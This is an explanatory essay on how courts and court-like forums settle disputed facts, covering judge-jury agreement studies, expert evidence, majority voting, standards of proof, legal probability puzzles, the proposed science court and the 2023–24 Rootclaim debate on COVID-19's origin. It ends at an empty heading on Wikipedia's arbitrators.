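Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so researchers have compared how two adjudicators would decide the same case. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. In more than 4,000 civil trials, the judge and jury agreed on who should win 78% of the time, according to Vidmar's *The Performance of the American Civil Jury*. When they disagreed, the jury was about as likely to favour the defendant as the claimant. When the jury ruled for the claimant, whether or not the judge would have, its awards averaged about 20% more than the judge would have given.

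A later study of 67 civil trials found 63% agreement between judges and juries, although this figure was inferred from the judges' ratings of each verdict. Disagreement was no more common in complex cases. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that agreement in Kalven and Zeisel's personal injury cases was also equally high in easy and difficult trials. If juries had often failed to understand the evidence, they should have disagreed with judges more when it was difficult.

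Kalven and Zeisel also found that judges and juries agreed in 78% of 3,576 criminal trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 and found 75% agreement, ranging from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona. In 19% of the trials in each study, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. The reverse happened in only 3% of the older trials and 6% of the newer ones. Juries seemed to require stronger evidence than judges to convict.

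These agreement rates are less impressive than they sound because judges and juries would often agree by chance. Spencer (2006) points out in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that both convict most defendants, so they would have agreed in 62% of the criminal trials by chance. The civil figure of 78% is better evidence of skill because claimants win about half of civil jury trials, so chance would produce only about 50% agreement.

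Spencer also used the agreement rate to estimate how often juries are right. Suppose the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If we exclude hung juries, the newer criminal trials had 77% agreement, which gives a *p* of 87%, so about one verdict in eight would be wrong. The same formula gives a *p* of about 87% for Kalven and Zeisel's civil trials.

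The true figure is probably lower. A witness who lies well may fool both the judge and the jury, and the formula treats most of their agreement as a sign that both are right. Spencer therefore regards 87% as an upper estimate, assuming that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries.

Medical cases offer a more independent check. Insurers in New Jersey had doctors review claims privately to help decide which to settle. Juries later decided 988 of those claims, and Vidmar reports that their verdicts tended to match the doctors' ratings. In a smaller study, one hospital went to trial 26 times. It won all 13 cases in which reviewers had rated the care as good, and the four it lost had all been rated as bad or ambiguous. The doctors might have been lenient towards colleagues, but juries were clearly not deciding at random or simply siding with injured patients.

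### Choosing between experts

The judge in the cellar case needs experts because she doesn't understand hydrology, but she seems to need that same understanding to tell which expert is right.

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed what a layperson can use to choose between experts: how well each answers the other, what other specialists think, and each expert's qualifications, interests and past record. The judge may not be able to check the hydrologist's equations, but she can notice that he has no explanation for the dry cellar next door, and she can ask how often he has testified for builders.

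In interviews that Vidmar describes, jurors discussed experts' motives and credentials and dismissed many of the experts as "hired guns". In a mock antitrust trial, jurors thought an expert who used complex statistics knew more than one who used a simple comparison, but they found him harder to follow. The two experts were equally persuasive.

Scepticism doesn't help much if jurors distrust both experts equally. The law professor Richard Lempert examined reports of 12 complex trials and found no clear evidence that the juries had been bewildered. But he thought only a specialist could have understood the expert evidence in two of them. In another trial, the jury found that Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, had caused birth defects, arguably against the scientific evidence. Joseph Sanders interviewed the jurors and found that they had worked hard but differed greatly in how well they could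 summarise the science. He put much of the blame on the defence lawyers' presentation and the judge's instructions.

Replacing the jury with a judge may not solve the problem, since judges misunderstand statistics too. Lawyers also told researchers that they cut and simplified their evidence for juries but not for judges, whom they expected to sort through it themselves.

A court can appoint its own expert. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to review claims that silicone breast implants caused disease of the immune system and connective tissue. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show such a link. But federal judges rarely appoint experts, and in a survey published in 1993 only about a fifth had ever done so. A judge who cannot assess the parties' experts cannot really assess the court's expert either, so whoever chooses that expert may in effect decide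 the case. American rules reduce this danger by letting both sides question the court's expert and call their own.

Australian courts popularised another method, which English courts also use. The experts meet before the trial and write down where they agree and where they differ. They then testify side by side and question each other, while the judge leads the discussion.

In the cellar case, the judge might find that both experts use the same formula for the flow and disagree only about whether the neighbour's driveway also drains into the pipe. She can't check the formula, but she can have someone pour a bucket of dyed water on the driveway. Judges who have used this method mostly like it, but that doesn't show it makes their decisions more accurate. A confident expert may still overwhelm a hesitant one who is right.

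### Five judges instead of one

Another way to reduce mistakes is to have more people decide. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgment. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
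- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

If five judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. With 11 such judges the figure rises to 92%, and it approaches 100% as more are added. But if each judge is usually wrong, a majority does worse than a single judge. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time.

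But judges' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose all five rely on the same report about the storm. In 75% of cases the report is sound, and each judge is right 90% of the time. In the other 25% it is misleading, and each judge is right only 10% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority is almost always right when the report is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time, however many judges are added.

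Shared politics can do the same. Suppose the dispute is over a political question and all five judges support the same party. Each judge follows the party's view half the time and thinks independently the other half. The party's view and each judge's independent view are both right 70% of the time.

| Who decides | How often the decision is right |
|---|---|
| One judge | 70% |
| Five independent judges | 84% |
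| Five judges relying on the same report | 75% |
| Five judges who each follow the party half the time | 75% |
| Five judges, three of whom always follow the party | 70% |

A very large panel of the half-loyal judges would do worse than a panel of five. Their independent opinions would balance out so reliably that the party's view would always decide the vote, and accuracy would fall back towards 70%.

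A secret ballot stops the judges from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake for the same reason. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say that shared evidence breaks Condorcet's assumption in arguably every courtroom case and in many expert panels.

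When judges decide on the record alone, the parties can answer everything the judges see, but all the judges see the same evidence. Extra judges can correct one another's misreadings of the record, but they cannot make up for a document that the builder never disclosed. People who set up a panel can make it more likely to decide correctly by choosing members with different politics and training, and by having each one write down an opinion before hearing the others'.

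### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose the judge has heard everything and thinks there is a 60% chance that the builder's work caused the flood. The standard of proof determines how probable the claim must be before she may accept it. In a civil case the claimant, here the homeowner, usually has the burden of proof, and the standard is "more likely than not". The homeowner therefore wins, but would lose if the judge thought the chance was exactly 50%.

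This standard produces the fewest expected mistakes. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, a ruling for the homeowner has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong, and a ruling for the builder has a *p* chance. Ruling for the homeowner is therefore less likely to be a mistake whenever *p* is above 50%. In 100 cases like this one, a court using this standard would rule for every claimant and make about 40 mistakes, while a court that required 75% would rule for every defendant and make about 60. This assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate.

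If one kind of mistake costs more than the other, the standard should change. The judge should rule against the defendant only if:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of wrongly ruling against him / cost of wrongly ruling for him

If a wrong ruling against the defendant is as bad as a wrong ruling in their favor, the threshold for ruling against them is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a ratio of ten gives a threshold of roughly 90%, which is close to how some people interpret the criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt". American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some serious civil matters, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. If it means 75% to 80%, it treats a wrong ruling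 against the defendant as three or four times as bad as the opposite mistake.

People may not apply these standards as the law intends. In a 1971 study that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, judges put the civil standard at 61% on average, and jurors put it at 77%. The jurors put the criminal standard at 79%, so they hardly distinguished between the two. If jurors applied a 77% standard in civil cases, they should have ruled for defendants much more often than judges did. Kalven and Zeisel found no such pattern, so jurors' verdicts may be more sensible than their stated percentages suggest.

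In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, Kaplow (2015) objects to making fewer mistakes the goal, since courts could avoid all wrong verdicts by holding no trials. A lower standard of proof might make careless builders take more care, but it might also drive careful builders out of the trade for fear of wrongly losing a lawsuit. Kaplow thinks the standard should depend on these effects, which can't be worked out from the probability in a single case. The 50% rule is therefore best for getting the most decided cases right, but not necessarily for preventing flooded cellars.

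### Winning with a story that is probably false

The rule also causes problems when a claim has several parts. Suppose a second contractor worked on the drain, and the homeowner has to prove both that the builder's crew laid the last stretch of pipe and that this stretch caused the flood. The judge thinks each is 70% likely. American judges generally tell juries to consider each element of a claim separately, and on that approach the homeowner should win. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so she wins with a claim that is probably false.

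One reply is that the elements of a claim are often related. If a single reliable witness supports two of them, they may be true or false together. The joint probability of two elements that are each 70% likely can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. This reply doesn't help when the elements are independent.

Some scholars think the fact-finder should compare the two sides' stories instead of measuring one of them against 50%. Here there are four possible stories:

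| | The last stretch caused the flood | Something else did |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's crew laid it | 49% | 21% |
| The other contractor laid it | 21% | 9% |

The homeowner's story is more than twice as likely as any of the others, so it is the best explanation. But the builder should win if any of the other three stories is true, and their combined probability is 51%. A court that always chose the best single story would be wrong in 51 of 100 such cases.

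The law professor Kevin Clermont replies that legal fact-finding uses beliefs, not probabilities. He argues that a fact-finder who believes two claims to the same degree can believe both together just as strongly, so the number never falls to 49%. This may describe how people think, but if the 70% estimates are accurate and independent, the homeowner's whole claim is still true 49% of the time.

A court could instead apply the standard to the whole claim. This would reduce mistakes, but a claimant with five independent elements would then have to prove each to a probability of about 87%. Her chances of winning would depend partly on how many elements the law happened to divide the claim into.

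People outside court have less reason to put up with the paradox, because no law requires them to consider each step separately. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, there is only a 33% chance that all five are true, yet an audience that votes on one step at a time would accept them all.

### The gatecrashers

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a different puzzle in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There are no paper tickets or witnesses to show who paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, so the organiser should win. He could then sue every other spectator and win, even though 499 of them paid.

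Most people think the organiser should lose. Vidmar reports that when Gary Wells presented similar cases to 740 students and 111 experienced trial judges, neither group gave much weight to bare statistics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* collects several replies. The statistician and lawyer David Kaye argued that the fact-finder should lower the probability when the evidence is this thin, because an organiser with a good case could normally produce something better. This reply works if the organiser was careless or is hiding something, but in Cohen's story there is no other evidence to find.

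Another reply is that the spectator belongs to many groups. Half of this crowd may have sneaked in, but perhaps only 2% of retired schoolteachers do, and it isn't obvious which figure to use for a retired schoolteacher in the crowd. But ordinary evidence has this problem too, since a court that trusts an eyewitness also has to decide which other eyewitnesses to compare her with.

In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher pointed out that the statistic would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. A court that relied on it would therefore give people no reason to pay, since paying would not protect them from losing the case. An eyewitness, by contrast, would probably have said something else if the spectator had paid.

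A few scholars accept the result and think our intuitions are wrong. People trust eyewitnesses who are often wrong, and courts might make fewer mistakes if they trusted statistics more. In the rodeo case, though, ruling against all 1,000 spectators produces 499 mistakes, only two fewer than ruling for all of them.

Statistical evidence can be much stronger than this. Charles Nesson described a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one picked at random. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) lists the gatecrasher and conjunction problems among the difficulties theorists must resolve before they can build a general probabilistic model of legal proof.

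The gatecrasher puzzle mostly disappears in a discussion. If someone asks whether a spectator paid, a participant can correctly answer "there's a 49.9% chance", and nobody loses money as a result.

### When nobody has to win

Ross observes that a court cannot end its work with a "maybe", because an accused person must either go to prison or go free. Diamond and Lempert note that scientists, by contrast, often withhold judgment until they have more evidence.

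A probability is also more useful than a verdict to people with different decisions to make. Suppose a forum concludes that there is a 60% chance that the shallow slope caused the flood. A neighbour with an identical pipe could replace it for $5,000. If another such storm is coming and a flood would cost $90,000, replacing the pipe is worthwhile at any probability above about 6%. A trade association deciding whether to expel the builder might require 90%. If the forum announced only that the homeowner had won, the neighbour would still know enough to replace the pipe, but the association might expel the builder on evidence well short of its standard.

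Kaplow makes a similar point about licences and new drugs. When the possible harm is great and the benefit is small, a regulator should refuse permission even if the product is probably safe. A forum that reported only "probably safe" would not give the regulator the probability needed to decide.

A forced verdict is still useful when somebody has to act by a certain date. If the homeowner must decide before winter whether to dig up the pipe, waiting for more evidence means leaving it in the ground. A deadline can also stop adjudicators from answering every hard question with "it's complicated," which would spare them from ever having to admit a mistake.

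But a forum can get much of this benefit without a verdict by requiring a probability instead. Someone who says 90% on many questions should be right about nine times in ten, and other people can check this on the questions whose answers later become known. Where the evidence is too poor for a useful estimate, the adjudicator can say what is missing, as in "undecided until someone measures the area that drains into the pipe", so that people know what to do next.

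### Who has to prove an unorthodox claim?

Many people would put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees with the experts. There is a good reason for this, but it is easy to count that reason twice.

Suppose an adjudicator gives an unorthodox claim a 1% chance of being true before looking at the evidence. Those are odds of 1 to 99, so its supporters need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. If each independent piece of evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true, they need five pieces to pass 50%. A claim that started at 50% would need only one.

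The low starting probability already places a heavy burden on the claim's supporters. If the adjudicator also demands 95% certainty because the claim is unorthodox, they need a ratio of 1,881. A standard that high makes sense if wrongly accepting the claim would do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it, but not as a second penalty for being unusual.

The starting probability should also depend on why the experts agree. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren thought that a bacterium caused many of them, and they later won a Nobel Prize for showing it. Thousands of doctors disagreed at first, but most had learned the acid theory from the same teaching and had never tested it. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been, just as it is when several judges rely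 on one report. A consensus deserves more weight when several groups have reached it by different methods.

Who should have to produce the evidence is a separate question. Shin's argument about silence suggests giving that duty to whoever is more likely to have the evidence. If a resident claims that a factory is polluting a river and only the factory has measured the discharge, she should not lose just because she has no measurements. Courts also divide the burden within a case. If the builder says the homeowner sued too late, he generally has to prove it, even though she has the burden on the main claim. Similarly, someone who defends the orthodox view by saying "dozens of studies have refuted this" should have to link to the studies.

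A claim may still be true even if its supporters fail to meet their burden of proof. A civil court treats an unproven claim as false because it has to decide who pays. Scottish criminal juries long had a third verdict, "not proven", which freed the accused just as "not guilty" did, but critics complained that it left acquitted people under suspicion. A verdict on a scientific claim doesn't put anyone on trial, so a forum can safely record the claim as "not shown" and list the evidence that would change the answer.

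## What happened when court procedure was tried on scientific and public questions?

In 1976 a White House task force recommended testing a tribunal that would hear both sides of a scientific dispute and could report that the answer was not yet known. It came to be called the science court and is still the best-known attempt to use court procedure outside the law. Two later experiments went further. Since 2004 Wikipedia has had an elected committee that hears evidence and issues rulings, and in 2023 two men staked $100,000 each on a judged debate about the origin of COVID-19.

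### Kantrowitz's proposal

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a science court in 1967. Governments often have to act before scientists agree, and he thought the usual advisory committees handled this badly because their members often had fixed opinions and did not answer to the public. He suggested three remedies: separate the scientific question from the political and moral ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results (Jurs, *Science Court*, 2010). In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges.

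The sociologist Allan Mazur had independently reached a similar idea after studying disputes over nuclear power and the fluoridation of water. In *The Science Court* (1993), he recalls newspaper advertisements in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power one day and hundreds supported it on another. The experts talked past each other, and a reader could not tell where they disagreed.

Both men served on the task force, which Kantrowitz chaired. Its procedure had five steps:

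1. Groups with an interest in the dispute apply to argue it, and the court picks a case manager for each side, much as a government agency picks a contractor.
2. Each case manager submits statements of scientific fact, with supporting documents. Recommendations about what the government should do are not allowed.
3. Each side accepts or challenges the other's statements, and a referee tries to settle any differences that are only about wording.
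4. The case managers argue the remaining points at a public hearing, where they can cross-examine each other.
5. A panel of scientists reports which statements both sides accept, gives its findings on the others, and says where nobody knows enough to decide. It can also suggest research that would help.

The science court's judges would come from fields related to the one in dispute, so they could follow the argument without having taken part in it. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts*, thought this looked more like arbitration than a trial because the panel would be assembled for one case. The task force wrote that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", but it hoped to provide a credible technical basis for urgent decisions.

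In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, left the meeting in favour of a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter had supported the general idea during his campaign, but after he replaced Gerald Ford as president that month, his administration did not pursue it. Kantrowitz later concluded that elected officials did not want anything that would "limit their flexibility to state the scientific facts as they wanted".

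### The power line in Minnesota

The one serious attempt to hold a science court on a public controversy came that spring. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to build a high-voltage line across 172 miles of western Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let the line follow the highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, according to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a Physics Today article that also covered the science court. The cooperatives therefore routed the line diagonally across farmers' fields.

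Staff for the new governor, Rudy Perpich, sorted the farmers' complaints into three groups. They thought the courts should deal with compensation and the legislature with whether the cooperatives had followed the siting law. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court to decide the third group, health and safety. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

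The two sides never agreed on what the court should consider. The cooperatives wanted it to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line, whether it could go elsewhere, what it would do to farming, and whether the cooperatives should be able to take land by compulsory purchase. They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich rejected both requests in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

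Barry Casper, a physicist at a nearby college, and his colleague Paul Wellstone interviewed the protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. They had raised it partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave them a place to do so. They objected chiefly to "the sacrifice of their land without their consent". Not all of them dismissed the idea of a science court, though. A protest newsletter from December 1977, described in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, called for one as well as a halt to construction.

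A favourable finding on health would probably not have ended the protests. A state agency held hearings and rejected the claims of harm, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld its decision. According to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020), opponents still blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunfire injured a guard.

The parties could not agree on which issues to argue, which the pleadings would define in a lawsuit. A court can enter a default judgment against a side that stays away, but the governor had no similar power.

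### Eleven fusion reactors

Officials with more control over the participants did hold something like a science court that spring. The federal energy agency had to choose among eleven unconventional designs for a fusion reactor and thought ordinary peer review would take too long. For each design, it appointed advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, and critics to find its weak points. A panel made up mostly of physicists and reactor specialists then scored each design on its physics, whether engineers could build it, and whether anyone would want the finished reactor.

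James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased. He thought the scores forced the panel to make difficult choices, but that its examination of individual problems mattered more than the totals. He also said the participants had behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that some critics came to support a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. Other critics misunderstood their role or did not take it seriously.

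The experiment with law students suggests that a design could have scored too well if its advocate was keen and its critic half-hearted. The agency could reduce this error by comparing designs that had all gone through the same process, but only if the critics were about equally good.

Kantrowitz thought the process worked because the agency "was indeed in possession of enough power" to impose it. The agency paid for fusion research, so a scientist who refused to take part could expect to lose funding.

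John Bailar, the editor of a cancer journal, proposed a science court on the routine use of X-rays to screen women for breast cancer. He reported that the possibility alone was enough to make the medical societies agree on guidelines.

### Getting opponents to write down what they disagree about

Mazur tested the first half of the procedure himself, on a dispute over power lines in New York. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes how he refereed between two scientists who thought the lines were dangerous and four experts who did not. His co-authors were the two critics, although he says he acted independently of them at the time.

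In their first list, the critics claimed that electric and magnetic fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people, that fields from the lines probably will, and that nobody can show that such effects are harmless. The other experts replied that these claims were too vague to test. To refute the first, they would have had to rule out every possible effect on the human body.

The chapter gives other examples of claims that are hard to refute. A scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft said that their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which would be true even if the reduction were 0.1%. "Probably" has the same problem unless the speaker says how probable. Even precise language can mislead. Researchers who find extra cancers may report "no significant effect" if there was a 6% chance of seeing at least that many by luck, because the conventional limit is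 5%.

The critics then rewrote their list to claim that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. For each they named measurements, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to call false, while a third wanted the critics to state the field's strength and list every measurement.

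The exchange also cleared up the critics' mistaken belief that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible. He told Mazur that he had never held that view. The two sides had appeared at the same hearings for about three years without discussing their disagreements directly.

Pleadings do this in a lawsuit, and Mazur did it with a few letters. But a precise question can leave out something important. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified magnetic fields from power lines and appliances as possibly carcinogenic because of a weak statistical link with childhood leukaemia, which was not on the critics' list. A science court that rejected every item on that list would have answered the question correctly, but a reader might still have been left too confident that the lines were safe.

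Mazur and colleagues could not get the two sides to go on to a debate because the experts who defended the lines refused. One said a debate might lend scientific credibility to arguments that did not deserve it. Another worried that an untried court might "go wrong" and contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences.

### Can facts be separated from values?

The most common objection to the science court was that its first step, separating scientific issues from policy issues, was impossible. Casper argued that choosing which questions matter is itself a political decision. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin thought that facts could be isolated when they involved simple measurements, but that people seldom needed a court for those. Vice President Al Gore's team reported in 1993 that the idea had "withered on the vine", largely because of doubts that the two kinds of issue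 could be separated.

Mazur called this objection a red herring. People can ask how many cancers a nuclear plant will cause each year without asking how many a society should accept in exchange for the electricity. He wanted to remove only the values that made supporters and opponents of a plant report different facts, and that had been easy in his trials. He didn't claim that the question about cancers was free of all values, since everyone involved may share some assumptions.

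He seems to be right about the wording of individual claims, and the New York letters are good evidence for this. But Casper was concerned with which claims get a hearing, and the Minnesota case supports him. Whether the fields make people ill was a factual question, but by asking only that, the governor would have left out most of what the farmers cared about. Kantrowitz replied that a court could also consider the wider issues, as long as it stuck to their factual basis. For example, it could ask how much electricity the region would use in ten years, but it could not decide whether that was a good enough reason to take a farmer's land.

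Deciding how to treat missing evidence also involves values. Suppose there are no good studies of people living near the lines. A panel asked whether anyone has shown that the fields are harmful would have to say no, and it would also have to say no if asked whether anyone has shown that they are safe. Both answers would be correct, but each side would quote the one that suited it. Field notes that the US Supreme Court has allowed a regulator to lean towards overprotection when the evidence on cancer is uncertain, so the law sometimes makes this decision openly. A panel can avoid making it in secret by reporting a probability or by answering both questions.

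### Too much authority or too little

Other critics worried about what would happen after a ruling. Even Martin (1977), who defended Kantrowitz's version, examined its dangers in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, including the risk that researchers with a minority view would lose their funding. Some critics compared the plan to Orwell's *1984*. Mazur complained that the name "science court" made people think of Galileo's trial. A journalist had coined it, and Kantrowitz preferred "Institution for Scientific Judgment".

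Eugene Garfield, who founded a widely used index of scientific papers, thought a science court with real authority might stifle public debate, while one without it would be just another advisory panel whose opponents carried on as before. *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (Garfield, 1989) reprints an earlier essay with this argument. He doubted that the court needed judges, because he thought the public could listen to both sides and decide. He thought a different kind of science court might help with accusations of fraud and disputes over who made a discovery first.

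Critics also objected that requiring neutral judges could exclude the people who knew most, as it can in court, and that cross-examination could make the process slow and expensive. Field mentions a federal hearing, under trial-like rules, on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. It lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. Banks (1980) reviewed the Minnesota attempt in *Science Court Proposal Retrospect Literature Review and Case Study* and called the plan "profoundly naive, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable" (quoted in Jurs).

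### Mazur drops the judges

Kantrowitz later held small hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth. One was about whether chemicals had made people ill at Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood next to a waste dump, and another was about whether President Reagan's planned missile defence could work. The hearings were run like college seminars, with a rule against discussing policy.

Looking back on these trials and his own, Mazur concluded, to his surprise, that the opponents agreed on much more than they had thought, and that the questions they still disagreed about could not be answered, usually because nobody had the data. A panel of judges would only have reported this, so he would now leave out the judges and have a referee help the two sides write a list of what they agreed on and a shorter list of what they didn't.

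Second, the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part. The winning side had to be pushed, since it had little to gain from a hearing and might lose ground. Something similar happened in 2017, when Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a public "red team, blue team" debate on climate change. Many climate scientists opposed it because they thought it would make a settled question look open, and the White House stopped the plan.

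Mazur's case for dropping the judges is weaker than his case for the lists. "Unanswerable" meant that neither side was clearly right. But people who have to act still need to know whether the chance of harm is 2% or 40%, and two opponents are unlikely to agree on a number. Field also thought a third party who could declare the evidence inadequate might be essential, since a side that benefits from doubt has no reason to admit it. Parties to lawsuits often settle because they know a judge will decide if they don't.

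### Adding citizens

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the science court in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) but gave the decision to ordinary citizens. Scientists would argue for rival positions, and the citizens would question them before reaching a judgment. Pamuk accepts that facts and values are hard to separate, and takes this as a reason not to leave the decision to scientists. Citizens would hear which assumptions each expert had made and what would follow if those assumptions were wrong.

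This answers the farmers' complaint better than Kantrowitz did, because a jury could consider whether the line was needed. But jurors would again have to choose between experts whose work they cannot check. Nobody has tried it on a real policy decision.

Sevier (2014), in *Redesigning the Science Court*, tested which procedure people would prefer for lawsuits that depend on science. He had 280 people read about a woman who blamed a blood pressure drug for her illness. Each read one of four versions of the procedure and rated it from 1 to 7:

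| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side hires its own expert | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Each side picks an expert from an approved pool | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| The court appoints the expert, with no cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| The court appoints the expert, and both sides can cross-examine | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |

Legitimacy here means whether people felt that the procedure gave the parties a say and treated them with respect. Sevier's redesigned science court, the last procedure, ranked first on every measure. He would also give it a jury and judges who understand science.

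The last two rows differ mainly in cross-examination, and adding it raised the legitimacy score by 1.42 points. People also thought it made the result more accurate, but they had read only a short description, and the models of cross-examination suggest that this opinion can be mistaken. The experiment is better evidence about what people would accept. It suggests that they may trust an expert neither side chose if both sides can ask questions.

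### The $100,000 debate about COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by estimating a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios together. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 probably escaped from a laboratory, and it offered to bet $100,000 that it could defend its conclusions in a debate. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the question in his spare time, accepted and argued that the virus had come from an animal.

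The two men together chose the judges, Will Van Treuren, who had a doctorate in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. They were close to the kind of judge Kantrowitz wanted, because they knew neighbouring fields and had taken no part in the original dispute. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

The debate ran for three sessions in the winter of 2023–24. The sides exchanged slides and written questions beforehand. One session mainly covered the first cases in Wuhan, and another covered the genetics of the virus, for which Wilf brought in the biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin. In the last session, the two sides put the evidence together.

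Miller's argument relied heavily on the Huanan seafood market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked there or lived nearby, and it sold live wild animals of kinds that can carry similar viruses. He argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory across the city, it would be a strange coincidence for the outbreak to appear first at one of the few places where an animal virus was most likely to jump to people. Wilf replied that any virus spreads easily in a crowded indoor market, so the first noticed cluster might appear there wherever the virus came from.

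Wilf's side stressed a different coincidence. Wuhan has one of the world's leading laboratories for studying bat coronaviruses. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells and which its closest known relatives lack. In 2018 scientists, including some from Wuhan, applied for a grant to put such sites into coronaviruses. Miller answered that they did not get the grant, that similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, and that this one did not look like something an engineer would design.

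Both judges decided in February 2024 that an animal origin was more likely, so Miller won the money. They explained their reasoning and gave their estimates separately. Both gave a lot of weight to the early cases around the market, and neither thought the laboratory's location and the unusual genetic feature outweighed them.

Wilf accepted the loss but did not change his mind. He complained that the format rewarded whoever gave the most extreme numbers. Suppose one side says a piece of evidence is 10,000 times as likely if its theory is true, and the other says it is only twice as likely. A judge who doesn't know whom to believe may settle somewhere in the middle, such as the geometric mean (the square root of 10,000 × 2, or about 141). If the first side had said 100, the geometric mean would have been about 14, so exaggerating made its evidence look ten times as strong.

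Rootclaim's remedy is to allow for the chance that an argument contains a mistake. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind a ratio of 10,000 is wrong, and in that case the evidence would be expected under either theory, the ratio falls to about 99. This adjustment is sensible and few people make it, but it doesn't show that Wilf should have won. It applies to his own evidence too, and the sides would then argue about whether the chance of a mistake was 1% or 10%.

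The blogger Scott Alexander, whose long account brought the debate most of its audience, collected six sets of estimates from the two debaters, the judges, himself and another observer. The estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude, though he thought Miller's most extreme figures were partly meant to mock the method. Even the four people who had not taken a side differed by a factor of about 50. These four agreed on which theory was more likely, so the verdict was more reliable than any of the estimates.

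Alexander was about 90% confident in an animal origin after the debate. Many of his readers remained unconvinced and argued with the verdict at length. In a survey published around the same time by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists and other specialists put the chance of a natural origin at 77% on average. Alexander, an outsider who had followed the debate closely, ended up on roughly the same side as most specialists. That doesn't make the specialists right, but it suggests that the debate wasn't won just by the better speaker.

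Official bodies continued to disagree. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the records the group had requested. Miller and Wilf could not have obtained those records either. Their debate had two opposing advocates, a right of reply and neutral adjudicators, but no disclosure process. The most useful documents on this question may be ones that neither side has seen.

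### Wikipedia's arbitrators

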